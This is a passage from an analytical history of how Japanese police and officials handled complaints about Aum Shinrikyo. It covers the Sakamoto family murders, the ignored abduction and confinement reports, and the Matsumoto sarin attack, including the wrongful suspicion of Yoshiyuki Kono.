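The police initially handled the case as a disappearance, which left open the possibility that the family had left voluntarily. Lawyers who worked against Aum later complained that the police took a very long time to acknowledge a crime and neglected Aum's possible role in it. The police did have some reason for caution, since there were no bodies, no ransom demand and no damage to the door. Adults are also free to leave home without telling anyone, and many missing people return.

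The classification mattered because Article 189 of the Code of Criminal Procedure tells police to investigate when they believe that someone has committed an offence. They do not need proof at that stage. By 8 November the Kanagawa police knew that the family had disappeared without glasses, wallet or baby carrier. They also had a badge from a group the father was about to sue, and colleagues who could explain the dispute. The law allowed them to treat this as a suspected abduction. The family might still have left voluntarily, but the police could have kept checking for that through bank records and relatives while also investigating a crime.

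Sakamoto's fellow lawyers in effect ran their own missing-persons campaign, but they had no power to enter Aum buildings or make anyone answer questions. Yuji Nakamura, who had trained in the same year as Sakamoto, told the Public Security Intelligence Agency in November 2025 that he returned from London and in January 1990 joined a national association of lawyers formed to save the family. He attended its meetings every week.

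### Okazaki's letter

In February 1990 the police received much better evidence from Okazaki, who had left Aum and decided to blackmail it. According to his testimony, reported in The Japan Times' *The Asahara trial Okazaki tells of deals with guru police* (1997), he photographed the burial places and telephoned Asahara to ask for money. After Asahara refused, Okazaki posted an anonymous letter to both the Kanagawa police and the Yokohama Law Office, describing where to find Tatsuhiko's body in Nagano. He included maps and a photograph of a utility pole near the grave.

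Several days later Okazaki posted similar letters giving the locations of Sakamoto's and Satoko's bodies, and telephoned Asahara again. This time Asahara was willing to pay. Okazaki asked for 10 million yen, but Asahara found out that Okazaki already had 1.7 million and paid him the remaining 8.3 million. Okazaki then went to a post office in Yokohama and stopped the second set of letters before they were delivered, so the police had directions to only one of the three graves.

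The police searched the place on the map and found nothing. Neither Okazaki's testimony nor Kojima's interview explains why. Snow probably covered the ground, as it usually does in the Nagano mountains in February, and an error of a few metres in the map would be enough for a search party to miss an infant's grave. But the police could have used the utility pole as a landmark to search again in the spring, once any snow had melted.

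Even with Okazaki's confession to guide them, 1,000 police and forensic experts dug for two days in September 1995 before they found remains at two burial sites, Lloyd Parry reported in The Independent. If the Kanagawa police sent a much smaller party in 1990, its failure to find remains was weak evidence that the letter was a hoax. Few hoax letters about famous cases include a map and a photograph of a particular pole, as this one did.

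In September 1990 the police traced the letter to Okazaki. He told them that he had made it up and that Aum had nothing to do with the disappearance, later explaining at Asahara's trial that "the facts were too frightening". He kept meeting investigators regularly. He also phoned and met Aum members, including Niimi and Nakagawa, to find out whether the group meant to kill him.

Okazaki had strong reasons besides fear of Aum to lie in 1990. He testified that he had expected only to find Sakamoto's address and drive, but the court that tried Niimi found that Okazaki had strangled Sakamoto himself. In the appeal judgment that matches Okazaki's case, also published by Courts of Japan, the judges upheld his conviction for that murder and for strangling a follower nine months earlier. To tell the police how he knew about the grave, he would have had to confess to crimes that carried the death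 penalty. Prosecutors could offer him little in return, because Japan did not allow them to bargain over charges in exchange for evidence against others until 2018.

Even so, a retraction from a man with so much to lose should not have settled the matter. The police could have checked where he was on the night of 3 November and where the 8.3 million yen had come from. They could also have pressed him on why a recent defector from Aum would invent a grave and illustrate it. Okazaki did not confess until April 1995, when he became the first of the killers to do so. The Japan Times' *Leniency requested for Aum cultist* (1998) reports that his statements later helped lead police to the graves. His lawyers asked the court to spare his life, arguing that the facts would never have come out without him, but it sentenced him to death.

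### The quarrel over wiretapping

Some critics attribute the weak inquiry to an earlier dispute between the Kanagawa police and Sakamoto's firm, the Yokohama Law Office. In November 1986, Yasuo Ogata, head of the Japanese Communist Party's international department, discovered that his home telephone in Machida, Tokyo, was being tapped. The tapping was traced to security officers of the Kanagawa police. The head of the National Police Agency told parliament that the police did not tap telephones, and in 1987 prosecutors chose not to bring charges. In 1997 the Tokyo High Court held the state and Kanagawa Prefecture liable for the tapping. According to these critics, lawyers at the firm had pursued the Kanagawa police over the tapping, and detectives resented the firm and discounted what it told them about Aum.

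The wiretapping is well established, but it is unclear whether it affected the Sakamoto investigation. The argument that it did rests mainly on the force's motive and its slowness in the first weeks. The NPA's denial in parliament, three years before Sakamoto vanished, concerned only the wiretapping. No official inquiry asked the detectives how they regarded Sakamoto's law firm.

Several facts suggest that a grudge was not the whole explanation. The force acted on Okazaki's anonymous letter, although the search failed, and traced him within about seven months. Four years later, Kanagawa detectives still working on the case noticed a reference to sarin in an Aum newsletter. Kojima, who had been at the firm since 1984 and had good reason to be bitter, does not mention the wiretapping in his interview with Ishihama.

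The Tokyo police had no such quarrel with the firm, but they got no further. NHK reported in 2015 that they had received a tip about an Aum member's part in the murders, begun investigating the group's Tokyo premises in 1991, and stopped after two months because the crime had taken place in Yokohama. Bad feeling may well have made the Kanagawa police slower to trust Kojima about the badge, but it does not explain the later failures, which look more like the result of excessive caution and a rigid view of jurisdiction.

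### The choices at each step

The table sets out what the police could have done and what stood in the way.

| Choice | When | Grounds | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the case as a suspected crime | From 8 November 1989 | Belongings left behind, badge, dispute with Aum | None in law |
| Question Aum's leaders and those who had met Sakamoto | From 8 November 1989 | The same | They could refuse to answer |
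| Ask a judge for a warrant to search Aum premises | November 1989; stronger grounds from February 1990 | Badge and motive, then the letter | Innocent explanations for the badge; an anonymous letter; many Aum sites |
| Search the Nagano site again | Spring 1990 | Map and photograph | Cost, and doubt after the first failure |
| Take Okazaki to the site | From September 1990 | Police knew he had written the letter | He had retracted it and could refuse to go |
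| Ask Aum leaders in custody about the Sakamotos | October 1990 | Arrests over land offences | Legal limits on using one arrest to investigate another crime |

The search warrant is the hardest of these to judge. In November 1989 the police could have named an offence, abduction, and a group with a motive, but they had little to show that evidence would be in any particular building, so a judge might reasonably have refused. The police could at least have asked. Two cars full of men had waited near Sakamoto's home for five hours on the night of the abduction, and the police could have strengthened the request in the first weeks by finding out which Aum vehicles had been in Yokohama and who had been away from the group's communes that night.

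Another search in Nagano was the easiest option and the one most likely to have solved the case. It needed no cooperation from Aum and probably would not have risked a complaint about religious freedom. If the police had found the child's body in the spring of 1990, they could no longer have believed that the family had left voluntarily. They would also have known that the letter's writer had inside knowledge of a murder, and when they traced Okazaki in September, he could not have claimed that he had made it up.

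Police had another chance a month after they traced the former senior member, when Aum members were arrested over land offences. Japanese police can hold a suspect for up to 23 days on one offence before prosecutors must decide whether to bring charges. Detectives could have asked about the Sakamotos during that time, as long as the land case was not merely a pretext. They were also in regular contact with the former member, who knew exactly what had happened.

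### What an earlier arrest might have prevented

Aum killed 27 people in all, according to ABC News. Four of them were dead by the morning of 4 November 1989, so at least 23 died later. In a 2025 Associated Press report, Nakamura, who represents survivors and bereaved families, says the subway attack "could have been prevented". The reviewer of Kakimi's book, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, thinks the police might have stopped the later killings if they had been committed to solving the disappearance. Both spoke with hindsight, and Nakamura was a close friend of Sakamoto's, but what the killers went on to do gives their view considerable support.

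At least three of the six later played central parts in the group's worst crimes. According to the Niimi judgment, Murai was already running Aum's scientific and technical work in 1989. He took part in the Matsumoto attack, and in March 1995 he proposed releasing sarin on the subway, and Asahara then put him in charge of the operation. Nakagawa took part in the Matsumoto attack and three VX attacks, and Asahara ordered him to help make the sarin for the subway. Niimi took part in the same four attacks, and on 20 March 1995 he drove one of the five subway attackers to the station. One of the VX attacks, in January 1995, injured the chairman of the parents' association that Sakamoto had worked with.

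If police had arrested these men in 1990 and a court had convicted them, Aum would have lost them about three years before its chemist first made sarin. It might have found replacements, since it was recruiting science students and had plenty of money. Asahara would have been harder to replace, because he ordered the murders and supplied the doctrine that justified them. An investigation that led to him would probably have ended the weapons programme. But to convict him, prosecutors needed at least one of the six to testify that he had given the order. Okazaki was too frightened to testify in 1990, and the others still believed that Asahara had the right to decide who should die.

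An arrest without a confession might have achieved much less. Aum went on to make anthrax and sarin despite the October 1990 arrests. According to a history on the Public Security Intelligence Agency's website, the group saw the searches and arrests as persecution by the state. A second failed case, in which prosecutors had to release the suspects, could have deepened that hostility and made the leaders more careful about leaving evidence.

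The arrests would have come too late to save the Sakamotos, and the germ attacks of April and May 1990 might still have gone ahead unless police had found the body in the first search. The deaths in Matsumoto, more than four years later, would have been much easier to prevent. Even without a conviction, an open murder inquiry focused on Aum would have given police across Japan a reason to report what they heard about the group. Kakimi would then have inherited the inquiry when he took up his post in September 1993.

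## Acting on complaints against a religious group

The Sakamoto case was the most serious police matter involving Aum before 1994, but parents, neighbours and lawyers had been complaining about the group since before Tokyo certified it. Their complaints were mostly right, and in a few cases the truth was much worse than they had suggested. Yet police mounted only one large operation against Aum before March 1995, and it concerned a land purchase.

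### What people reported, and to whom

The table lists the main complaints. Most of it comes from the Asahara judgment published by Courts of Japan and a chronology by staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) and The Japan Times' *Aum leaders told to pay redress* (2000) each cover a single case. The account of what lawyers told the Kanagawa police comes from the lawyers themselves, and the police might describe their own response more favorably.

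| Complaint | Recipient | Response | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| By spring 1989: children who join Aum do not come home, and Aum turns visiting parents away | Tokyo Metropolitan Government | Delayed certification, then granted it | Members had already tied up and killed a follower who wanted to leave |
| 1989: parents report missing children; relatives allege kidnapping and assault | Police | No search of Aum sites that year | Same as above |
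| 1990: residents of Namino, Kumamoto Prefecture, oppose Aum's building on land it has bought | Kumamoto authorities | Arrests, and searches nationwide | Aum was trying to build a plant for phosgene, a poison gas, and moved the work to Namino |
| June–July 1993: foul smells and mist from Aum's building in Koto ward, Tokyo | Local environmental officials | Asked to inspect, met a refusal, kept a sample | Anthrax bacteria in the sample |
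| April 1994: Asahara's sermons mention sarin | Kanagawa police | Little interest, according to the lawyers | Aum had made sarin the previous August |
| 1994: Aum members have abducted an innkeeper | Miyazaki police and prosecutors | Declined to act, then accepted a complaint in September | A court found that members had drugged him and held him for about five months |
| Aum has confined a nurse in Yamanashi Prefecture | Yamanashi police | No search of the compound before 22 March 1995 | Police searching Aum sites found six former members in confinement |
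| September–October 1994: Aum gives initiates a drug resembling LSD; violence against a person at an Aum site | Kanagawa police | No search before the subway attack | Aum destroyed illegal drugs, along with nerve agents, in early 1995 |

### Families' reports of confinement

According to the judgment, parents repeatedly told the Tokyo officials handling Aum's application that a child had joined the group and not come home, or that Aum had refused to let them see the child when they visited. From about May 1989, Sakamoto was offering the metropolitan government information about these disputes and about laws Aum might be breaking. Some parents had also asked police stations to search for their missing children. That September, a group of relatives told the *Sunday Mainichi* that Aum made followers who could not afford the donations borrow the money and then work excessive hours to repay it.

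An officer who followed up such a report would often have found an adult who claimed to be there by choice and had signed papers that supported the claim. Aum gave new renunciants model documents to copy, which let Asahara decide on their treatment if an accident left them unconscious and gave him control of any claim for damages. If a 25-year-old woman had signed these and told the officer she was content, the officer had no obvious crime to investigate, and her parents' objections looked like a family quarrel.

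The same reasoning did not apply to minors. Parents in Japan had the legal right to decide where a child under 20 lived, so a 17-year-old's signature was not enough. It also did not apply to adults who had changed their minds. In January 1989, a 21-year-old renunciant told Aum that he wanted to go home and practise as a lay follower. Members put him in a converted shipping container, tied his hands and feet, and played him recordings of Asahara's sermons. They strangled him there in February. The police did not know about him, but they could have checked whether other members were staying willingly by asking to speak to them alone, away from Aum's premises. Aum could have refused, but that would have given the police a reason to keep asking.

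When Sakamoto met Aum's representatives on 31 October 1989, the group's lawyer told him that the children were the real victims and were thinking of filing criminal complaints against their parents for confinement. A local police station could therefore have received two allegations that the same person was being confined, one against Aum and one against the parents, and the easiest response would have been to dismiss both.

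### The innkeeper and the nurse

In March 1994 Aum members drugged and abducted an innkeeper from Kobayashi, in Miyazaki Prefecture, to get his property. His daughter was one of the abductors. When other relatives asked the police and prosecutors to rescue him, both declined because he was with his daughter.

This was a poor reason, because a daughter has no more right than a stranger to drug her father and lock him up. Japanese law does give families some special treatment over money, which may have caused confusion. Article 244 of the Penal Code exempts a child from punishment for stealing from a parent, but the exemption does not cover abduction or confinement, or protect accomplices from outside the family.

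The police accepted a complaint in September 1994, about when the man would have regained his freedom. Unlike in the Sakamoto case, they now had a living victim who could describe what Aum had done to him. The Senate staff write that the police also "charged" Aum with plundering his receipts. This probably describes what the complaint alleged, because the police began a compulsory investigation only after the subway attack. The man also made accusations publicly. In a memoir published by the Public Security Intelligence Agency, an assistant inspector in the Tokyo police recalls seeing him accuse his daughter on television, and knowing almost nothing else about Aum before the attack.

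In May 2000 the Miyazaki District Court ordered Asahara and two former senior members, one of them the doctor Ikuo Hayashi, to pay the abducted man and his family 15.8 million yen. They had asked for 57 million. The Japan Times reported that the presiding judge found Asahara had helped to plan the abduction but had not taken part in carrying it out.

Yamanashi police had a similar case involving a nurse whom Aum had confined in their prefecture. The case gave them a reason to look inside the group's main compound, but they did not search it before 22 March 1995. Meanwhile, Aum kept locking people up. Deseret News' *Tokyo police arrest top cult doctor* reports that police suspected Hayashi of confining a 23-year-old woman who had asked to leave in December 1994. Members allegedly beat and anaesthetised her at the complex near Mount Fuji, and she was confined until the day police began their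 searches.

### Civil disputes and matters of faith

Many complaints were about money or land. Japanese police have traditionally stayed out of private disputes over contracts and property, a principle called *minji fukainyū* (non-intervention in civil affairs). A parent whose son had given Aum his savings, or a landowner who felt tricked, could expect an officer to recommend a lawyer. In Matsumoto, a former landowner sued in 1992, claiming that Aum had bought a plot through a dummy company. Deceiving a seller about who is buying can be criminal fraud, but the dispute remained a civil case until Aum attacked the judges hearing it.

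The police also had a procedural reason to keep complaints informal. Under Article 242 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, police who accept a formal criminal complaint must promptly send the papers and evidence to a prosecutor. They have no such duty if they record the same facts as a request for advice.

Lawyers who worked against Aum maintain that the police also avoided acting because the group was a religion. This was reasonable for some complaints, since it was not the police's job to judge whether drinking a guru's blood speeds enlightenment or to stop an adult from paying a million yen to drink it. But in September 1994 the lawyers told the Kanagawa police that Aum was using a substance like LSD in its initiations, and LSD was illegal in Japan even in religious ceremonies.

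The lawyers' April 1994 report about sarin is harder to judge. Asahara had talked about sarin in a public sermon in the city of Kochi a year earlier, which the judgment quotes. But he was mostly arguing that plasma weapons would make chemical ones useless in a third world war, which was not a crime. A detective who read the sermon in April 1994 could reasonably have thought it odd and put it aside. After investigators identified sarin as the Matsumoto poison in July, the sermon would have been a very good reason to contact the lawyers again.

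### The fumes in Koto ward

Neighbours of Aum's eight-storey building in Kameido, a district of Koto ward in eastern Tokyo, made the complaints that came closest to exposing a weapon. According to a day-by-day reconstruction by Takahashi and colleagues, five residents reported foul smells to the local environmental health office on 29 June 1993. The next day the office registered 41 complaints, some of nausea and vomiting. Officials asked to inspect the building. When Aum refused, they took air samples outside.

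On 1 July neighbours saw mist coming from a cooling tower on the roof, and the office registered 118 complaints. Officials photographed the spraying, collected some of the oily, grey-to-black fluid running down the side of the building, and refrigerated it. On 2 July residents confronted Asahara, who agreed to stop using the device, clean the building and leave. When officials got inside on 16 July, they found black stains on the walls and no equipment.

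Aum members admitted after their arrests in 1995 that the group had been spraying anthrax. Nobody tested the fluid for bacteria until after November 1999, when local officials agreed, following long negotiations, to release the one remaining tube, which held 2.6 millilitres. A laboratory in Arizona cultured some of it overnight, and about a tenth of the colonies looked like anthrax. Genetic tests on 48 of them found a strain that Japanese vets used to vaccinate animals. This strain lacks the genes for the capsule that protects the bacterium in the body, so it rarely harms healthy people. The fluid was also at least 100,000 times too dilute for an effective weapon. A telephone survey of 39 local medical facilities in 1999 found no anthrax cases.

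It would be harsh to blame the environmental office for missing this. It was looking for the source of a smell, it could identify no clear danger to health, and no group was known to have sprayed anthrax at a city before. It also got the spraying stopped, as the neighbours wanted. Still, many people already suspected Aum of abducting a family, and the group had refused an inspection while spraying its neighbours with an unidentified fluid. An ordinary hospital laboratory could have grown the bacteria from the sample overnight if the police had taken an interest that summer and someone had thought to ask for a culture.

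The family of Kiyoshi Kariya, whom Aum later abducted, lived nearby. In a memoir published by the Public Security Intelligence Agency, his son remembers that the neighbourhood association campaigned against Aum and collected signatures calling for the group to leave, and that people were already linking Aum to the Sakamoto family's disappearance.

### Lawsuits and accusations of persecution

On 2 October 1989, when the first *Sunday Mainichi* article criticising Aum went on sale, Asahara and several followers protested at the magazine's office. Over the next few weeks, members leafleted the building and the area around the editor's home, and toured in loudspeaker vans. On 25 October, Aum sued for defamation. According to the judgment, Asahara also had members scout the building around the same time with a view to blowing it up.

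Aum kept filing lawsuits, more than 60 within 18 months of its certification, according to Schreiber's 2026 review of the press coverage. Most of them could help Aum without succeeding. A publisher sued for defamation in Japan has to show that what it printed was true, or that it had good reason to think so, and this is expensive when the story rests on parents' accounts of a closed commune. Members also physically attacked some reporters, and in September 1994 they attacked the journalist Shoko Egawa with poison gas.

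Officials were among Aum's first targets. Anyone in government who had followed Tokyo's dispute with the group over certification could conclude that obstructing it meant demonstrations and a court case, and that giving way ended both. The legal profession was slow to object to Aum's lawsuits. Three weeks after the subway attack, the Osaka Bar Association was considering disciplinary action against Aum's lawyer, Yoshinobu Aoyama, over suits that seemed to have no merit, according to *Aum Kids Not Allowed in Public Schools*, an entry for 11 April 1995 in a diary of the affair.

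Asahara's claims of persecution grew wilder. By April 1994 he was telling followers that aircraft sprayed him with poison gas wherever he went, according to an article by Andrew Marshall that Schreiber quotes. Aum also taught members that the Japanese state and the US military were planning to attack them with gas, so members saw nothing sinister in gas masks and air cleaners, although the group was making nerve agents on its own premises.

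### What senior officials said later

In 2018, the year Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers, four former senior police and prosecution officials talked to newspapers about their failure to act sooner. Fujita collected their remarks.

- Yukihiko Inoue of the MPD, who used the word "taboo", said Aum had hidden behind religious freedom, and he conceded that the police had not grasped the signs of danger.
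- Takaji Kunimatsu led the NPA, and a gunman seriously wounded him ten days after the subway attack. He said the police might have been too cautious because Aum was a religious group, and that the limits of each force's jurisdiction had prevented a national investigation. To the victims he could only say he was sorry.
- Katsuhiko Ikeda ran the Osaka police's security department at the time and later led the MPD. He said the police knew Aum as a suspicious group that caused trouble in many places, but shrank from it because of its religious label and so gathered too little intelligence. They were watching for bombs and guns, and did not regard chemical weapons as a realistic threat.
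- Tatsuo Kainaka was the Tokyo prosecutor who spoke of a fear of being accused of religious persecution, and he later became a Supreme Court judge. He said investigators and the media had noticed suspicious things about Aum, and he called that fear one of the factors that allowed the harm to spread.

These statements are more credible because men from two institutions admit to the same weakness, and the admission reflects badly on all of them. According to a study on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office, Aum's religious status probably did weaken investigators' resolve, even in January 1995. But the four describe slightly different failures. Kainaka says investigators saw the warning signs and held back, while Inoue says the police missed them. Kakimi, of the NPA, gave an account closer to Inoue's, telling The Japan Times (2025), "We didn't expect an attack."

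Ikeda's account suggests how both could be true: officers who are reluctant to look into a group collect little information about it, and the lack of information then makes the group seem harmless. This is plausible for the NPA, which depended on what the prefectural forces passed on, but less convincing for those forces, because villagers, parents and lawyers were bringing them the information unasked. After the attack, Fujita several times heard Hiroyuki Nagaoka, who chaired the parents' association, say in tears at meetings that he had warned them. Some of the association's members were parents of men later sentenced to death.

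One of the excuses, that Aum had caused no incidents in Tokyo and the MPD had no information on it, is wrong. Kazuo Kaneko, who headed the MPD's main detective division until shortly before the 1995 investigation, gave this as the reason his men had to look into Aum secretly after Matsumoto. But the environmental office in Tokyo's Koto ward had photographs of the spraying, and the MPD had looked into Aum's Tokyo premises in 1991 after a tip about the Sakamoto murders.

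A simpler explanation for some of the inaction is that Japanese police of the period often turned away complaints about private life, whether or not religion was involved. In 1999 officers at Ageo, north of Tokyo, altered a young woman's formal complaint about a stalker so that it read as an ordinary report, which spared them the duty to investigate. She was murdered that October, and no religious group was involved. The Miyazaki case looks much the same. The authorities cited the innkeeper's daughter as their reason for not rescuing him, and they could have given the same reason if she had belonged to a gang or a sales company. The taboo around religion probably explains why nobody set out to investigate Aum as an organisation, but it does little to excuse officers who did nothing after hearing that Aum had drugged and abducted a man.

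### The Kumamoto land case of 1990

The 1990 land case is the obvious test of the taboo. Around May, Aum acquired land in Namino, a village at the foot of Mount Aso in Kumamoto Prefecture, and began to build a commune there. Residents fought the project, and the press took up their cause. In late October and November, police made arrests and carried out nationwide searches over offences that included breaking the National Land Use Planning Act, which required the parties to a large land deal to notify the authorities in advance.

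Those arrested included Aoyama and Kiyohide Hayakawa, so the police had one of the Sakamoto family's killers in custody without knowing it.

It is less clear what happened in court. The Senate staff write that a Japanese court found Aum members guilty under the planning act in October 1990. That can hardly be right, since police made the first arrests only late that month. The staff probably mistook the date of the arrests for the date of a verdict. The judgment against Asahara describes the episode but mentions no conviction. The arrests did not drive Aum out of Namino, and in 1994 the village agreed to pay the group 920 million yen to leave.

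The police acted over a land deal and not over missing children probably mainly because the land case was easier to prove. Investigators could show from contracts and registers whether Aum had notified the authorities. They did not need a believer to testify or have to decide whether anyone was living in a commune of their own free will. They also had the support of a whole village, whereas the parents were scattered across Japan and each dealt with a different police station. Aum was a religious group in both cases, so the Kumamoto case suggests that the police could overcome their reluctance when an offence was easy to prove and the public was on their side.

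The case itself may have made them more reluctant afterwards. An officer considering a second operation in 1994 might well have remembered the citizens' group that protested about the first. This is a guess, because none of the four officials mentions Namino in the remarks that Fujita quotes.

### Whether police action disrupted Aum or emboldened it

Two accounts of Aum's dealings with the police seem to support opposite lessons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed former members for a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (2011, second edition 2012). According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), they found that the police pursued Aum in a "remarkably lax" way, but that when the police did act, they badly disrupted its weapons work and caused it to shelve its programmes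 several times. Danzig attributed this to the group's paranoia. The Senate staff, by contrast, report that several Japanese experts on Aum blamed the authorities' inaction for giving the group a "delusion of invincibility". The experts said that Aum had snatched former members and enemies off the street without interference, and that each success encouraged it to go further.

The judgment allows a partial check on Danzig's claim. In about September 1990 Murai, on Asahara's orders, started work on plants to make phosgene and the nitric acid for phosgene bombs. Police began their arrests and searches in late October. Aum never finished either plant, it dropped the plan in about August 1991, and Asahara did not talk about such weapons again until autumn 1992. This fits the idea that the police frightened Aum into stopping, but in October or November 1990, around the time of the searches, Murai's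 team moved the phosgene work to Namino, the village where the trouble had started, and apparently continued it for about nine more months. The court does not give a reason for the end of the project, and technical failure would explain it just as well.

Aum also used the pause to grow. Asahara went on television and toured abroad, while Murai's team built airships and walking robots to impress science students. The recruits included a graduate researcher in organic synthesis, very probably Masami Tsuchiya, who later developed Aum's sarin.

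The Koto ward episode is even weaker evidence that pressure stopped the weapons work. Neighbours forced Aum out of the building in July 1993, but this delayed the group by only a few weeks. Aum moved its anthrax cultures to Kamikuishiki and fitted out a truck as a sprayer. In July or August, Asahara rode in the truck as members sprayed bacteria in and around Tokyo.

In January 1995, the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported traces of sarin at Kamikuishiki. According to the Cabinet Office study, Aum then stopped all work on Satyan 7 and disguised it as a religious building, and senior members ordered Nakagawa to destroy about 20 litres of sarin and a smaller quantity of VX. Nakagawa later said they feared that an imminent police search would uncover the chemicals. The police did not search the site until eleven weeks after the report. Nakagawa failed to destroy all the ingredients, and members made more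 sarin from what was left.

Fear of a search could make Aum give up weapons it already had, but only while a search seemed likely. This helps reconcile Danzig's finding with the experts' complaint. It also suggests that the single raid in 1990, which had no follow-up, added to Aum's sense of persecution and gave the police time that they did not use.

The experts' case is stronger for the abductions. Members took the innkeeper in March 1994, and his relatives' appeals led nowhere. By the time they locked up the young woman in December, the Miyazaki police had had a complaint about the innkeeper for three months. In February 1995 they seized Kariya on a Tokyo street. People who expected the police to come after them would probably have been more careful. However, the staff do not name the experts, who were speaking after the subway attack, when everyone could see where the inaction had led.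 Aum had also tied up and killed a follower who wanted to leave. That was in early 1989, before the police had ignored much, so impunity cannot have started the violence.

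## Identifying the source of the sarin used in Matsumoto

By the summer of 1994, police in several prefectures had heard complaints about Aum, but nobody had linked the group to a mass killing. On the night of 27 June, its members released sarin in Matsumoto, a city in Nagano Prefecture about 160 kilometres west of Tokyo. Chemists identified the poison the next day. Police did not find physical evidence of its possible source until mid-November, and for most of that time their main suspect was one of the victims.

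### The attack and its target

The attack arose from a dispute over land. In 1991 Aum planned to build in Matsumoto, but residents fought the plan in court and the group had to settle for a smaller building. According to a summary by the Public Security Intelligence Agency, this left Asahara and his circle bitterly hostile to the court. A former landowner's suit to cancel a sale to Aum was still before three judges of the court's Matsumoto branch. The staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations report that hearings ended on 10 May 1994 and the ruling was due on 19 July. Asahara feared that Aum would lose and ordered his followers to attack the courthouse. They reached the city after the judges had gone home, so they attacked the judges' housing instead.

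Seven people died, none of them a judge. An eighth victim, Sumiko Kono, never recovered from her brain injuries and died in 2008. The attack succeeded in holding up the court's ruling. Schreiber reports that all three judges fell ill, one badly enough to be hospitalized, and that the court postponed the ruling indefinitely. Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who developed Aum's sarin, later told police that the group had also used Matsumoto to test its weapon.

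### How Yoshiyuki Kono became the suspect

Sumiko's husband, Yoshiyuki Kono, was a 44-year-old machinery salesman whose house was next to where the attackers parked. The Japan Times (2014) reports that he called for an ambulance at 11:09 pm and that the next emergency call came 29 minutes later. The gap made his house look like the source of the gas, though it fits equally well with his family having been the closest to gas released by someone else. The Senate staff mention witnesses who saw people in a vehicle releasing some kind of gas, but do not say when the police learned of these witnesses.

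Kono described the night in a lecture at Nagasaki University in December 2001, published as *松本サリン事件・犯人とされた私* ("The Matsumoto Sarin Case and I, Taken for the Culprit"). Shortly before eleven he heard a clatter in the back garden and found one of his dogs dead and the other convulsing. He wondered whether someone had thrown poisoned food into the garden. When he went back inside, his wife was convulsing too. Within about ten minutes his own sight had darkened and he could no longer stand.

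An officer from the Matsumoto station testified at Asahara's trial that the police who entered the victims' homes early the next morning had no gas masks and did not know what the gas was, according to The Japan Times (1998). Around noon, detectives asked Kono's son whether the family kept any chemicals, and he showed them a storeroom. By evening they had a warrant to search the house. At about ten that night they told reporters that they had seized chemicals, some of them lethal, and that the offence was murder.

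The warrant named no suspect, and the police did not yet know what had killed the victims or whether anyone had meant to kill them. Kono's lawyer, Nagata, said his anger that a judge had approved it was one of his reasons for taking the case. The approval also bears on the argument that Japanese law kept the police from acting, because the judge let them search a private home for evidence of murder within a day of the deaths, when they had little more than a location and a room full of chemicals.

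### What Kono's chemicals could and could not do

A study on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office, by a then instructor at the army's chemical school, reproduces the list of what the police took. They removed 23 containers on 28 June and eight more over the following week. The containers held potassium cyanide, silver cyanide, silver nitrate, powdered metals, copper and nickel compounds, cleaning fluids and three insecticides, among other things. Kono said he had bought the chemicals for developing photographs and making pottery. He had not used the storeroom for months. Dust covered everything, and most of the containers were still sealed.

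The cyanide can kill, which probably explains the first alarm, but it cannot be turned into sarin. Doctors had also noticed during the night that the victims' pupils had shrunk, which is not a usual sign of cyanide poisoning. The insecticides fit the symptoms better because they belong to the same broad family as nerve agents and affect the body in a similar way, but a householder cannot make sarin by mixing them.

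According to the Cabinet Office study, the culprit had to be someone with university-level training in organic synthesis who worked in an equipped laboratory and could freely obtain materials. The materials alone would have been expensive. Even if Kono had had the skill, he could not have made anywhere near the amount the attackers released. The instructor told his students at the time that Kono was almost certainly innocent.

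The police showed the list to researchers at the chemical school and asked whether the chemicals on it could yield sarin. One researcher immediately said it was impossible, and the officer asked whether he couldn't manage it somehow. This account came from a colleague and was printed many years later, so the wording may have been embellished, but the answer was chemically correct. In early July, however, a newspaper carried a historian's claim that a person with knowledge and experience could make sarin from products on open sale. A detective who wanted to keep suspecting Kono could therefore find an authority to support him, though the chemical school was a much better authority because some of its staff had worked on sarin themselves.

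The police also found sarin in Kono's pond, according to *Kōno Yoshiyuki*, a profile on Nippon.com. This showed where the gas had been but not who released it, since anyone releasing sarin next to his garden would have contaminated the pond.

### The press and the interrogations

Newspapers and broadcasters made the suspicion much harder to drop. On 29 June the public broadcaster NHK twice reported that the first caller had told ambulance staff he had made a mistake mixing chemicals. Kono says that NHK had already questioned two of the three ambulance men, who denied it, and that the third denied it later that day. Kono remembers telling the crew that his dog had died and that somebody might have poisoned the family. NHK did not correct the report for almost a year.

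The Asahi Shimbun reported that police had seized mixing vessels, which according to Kono were a pickle barrel and a dog's bowl. A newspaper photographed his garden from a helicopter and reported traces of liquid chemicals, which turned out to be heaps of weeds he had left to dry on the stepping stones. On the night of the attack, Kono believed he was dying, so he told his son that he might not make it and asked him to look after things. The Mainichi Shimbun reported this in a way that suggested guilt.

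Kono left hospital on 30 July, after 33 days, with a fever and a doctor's note limiting police interviews to two hours. Police interviewed him that day for seven and a half hours, starting with a lie-detector test, which he agreed to because he thought a refusal would look bad. A detective then told him that the machine had reacted when they asked whether he had told his son to hide containers, but would not show him the chart. Meanwhile, three detectives questioned his son, who was in his first year of high school. They falsely told the boy that his father had confessed, but he did not believe them. On 31 July another detective told Kono he was the culprit and demanded a confession for more than forty minutes. On 1 August Kono refused to come back.

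Almost all of this comes from Kono, who was very ill at the time and had good reason to be angry. Some of his inferences are guesses. For example, in the warm-up for the lie-detector test, the examiner correctly named the numbered card Kono had drawn, and Kono suspected that the cards were so grubby from use that the examiner could tell them apart. But the official seizure list supports his account of the chemicals, and later events proved him right on all the important points.

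The police never arrested or charged him. Suspicion lifted only after they searched Aum's compounds in March 1995 and found a chemical weapons laboratory. The media took about a year to apologise, and the Nagano police did not formally apologise until summer 2002, according to *The Sentencing of Asahara*, an article in the Asia-Pacific Journal.

### How an early suspect narrowed the inquiry

Detectives had good reason to start with Kono. He had made the first call, his family had fallen ill first, and he kept poisons. Their mistake was to keep him as the suspect and change the theory whenever the evidence contradicted it. Early reports said he had botched a batch of weedkiller. After chemists identified sarin, which nobody makes by accident, detectives asked whether he had made it to test its power or to frighten people. They had found no suitable equipment, so they supposed that his son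 had hidden it.

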